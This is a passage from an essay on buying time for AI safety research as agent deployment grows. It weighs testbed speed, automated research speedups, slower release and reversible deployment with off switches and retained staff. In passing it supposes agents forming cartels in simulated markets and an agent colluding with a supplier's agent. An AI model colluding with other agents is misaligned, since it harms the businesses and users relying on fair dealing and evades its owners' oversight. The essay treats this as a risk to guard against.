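Raising money, hiring people and building the testbed take far more time than running the tests, though faster testing would help. A laboratory that can run 10,000 agents at once could finish all 300 four-hour runs of the earlier 100-agent market in 12 hours, while a university team that can run only one market at a time would need 50 days. By comparison, nearly six months after the funding call opened, no project seems to have been announced. A testbed that is ready before a new model comes out would save more time than a faster computer, and so would a fund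 that could pay for small experiments within weeks.

Extra computers also can't shorten a process whose steps depend on each other. If a cartel takes 500 rounds of trading to form, the agents have to play all 500 in order. A simulation can run them faster than a real market would, but it then leaves out the people who would respond overnight.

AI systems could do some of the research. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but does not rule out a threefold improvement. Suppose safety research gained as much. If agents can speed up a share *f* of a project by a factor *k*, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

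1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

If half the work on a two-year project goes three times as fast, the whole project goes 1.5 times as fast and takes 16 months. The length of task that models can do would then grow 16-fold during the project, instead of 64-fold. If all the work went three times as fast, the project would take eight months and task length would grow only fourfold.

That gain depends on AI development staying at its present speed. If development also went three times as fast, task length would double about every 40 days and would again grow 64-fold before the eight-month project ended. So automated research leaves more time for safety work only if it helps safety researchers more than it helps developers. There is some reason to think it will help developers more. Understanding AI describes a September study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, in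 which teams of agents helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. A developer can see within hours whether a change has improved a model's score, but a safety researcher may not know whether a simulated market resembles a real one until the real market opens.

Slower release is the most direct way to gain time, and several people have called for it. A lasting slowdown would help more than a short pause. On IDC's forecast, the number of agents would grow 6.3-fold over a two-year project. A single three-month pause would reduce this to about fivefold, while rules that stretched the doubling time from nine months to 18 would reduce it to 2.5-fold. The rules could also apply only to dealings between agents of different owners, so that a company could keep using agents internally while markets slowly admitted other owners' agents. That would limit the risk that researchers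 understand least while leaving most of today's business unaffected.

Deployment is slower in some places than in others. *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic* (Hale, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that agent use is rising across Europe but still lags behind other markets. European operators could learn from what goes wrong elsewhere if companies there publish it.

Reversible deployment follows Collingridge's advice most closely, because it limits the harm from problems discovered late instead of trying to discover them earlier. Some companies already do a little of this to control spending. At Cisco, where 32,000 employees began to work with agents, each manager has a limit on the tokens their agents may use and can switch off an agent that isn't worth its cost. The same controls would let a manager withdraw an agent that was found to be colluding with a supplier's agent. In China, three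 government bodies issued guidelines in May under which users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them, according to OhmyNews.

An off switch is only useful if people can manage without the agent. In the Guangzhou metro, staff used to confirm an alarm and send someone to check the equipment, and they could presumably do so again if the agents failed. But the agents' supplier says they can cut maintenance costs by 15 to 20%. If the metro makes that saving by keeping fewer technicians, the agents will become harder to remove each year. An operator could guard against this by switching its agents off for a day every few months and checking that the work still gets done. It would have to include spare staff in the cost of using agents, and a competitor that skipped the precaution would have lower costs.

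Reversible deployment also buys no time where a shutdown can't undo the harm, as with leaked medical records.
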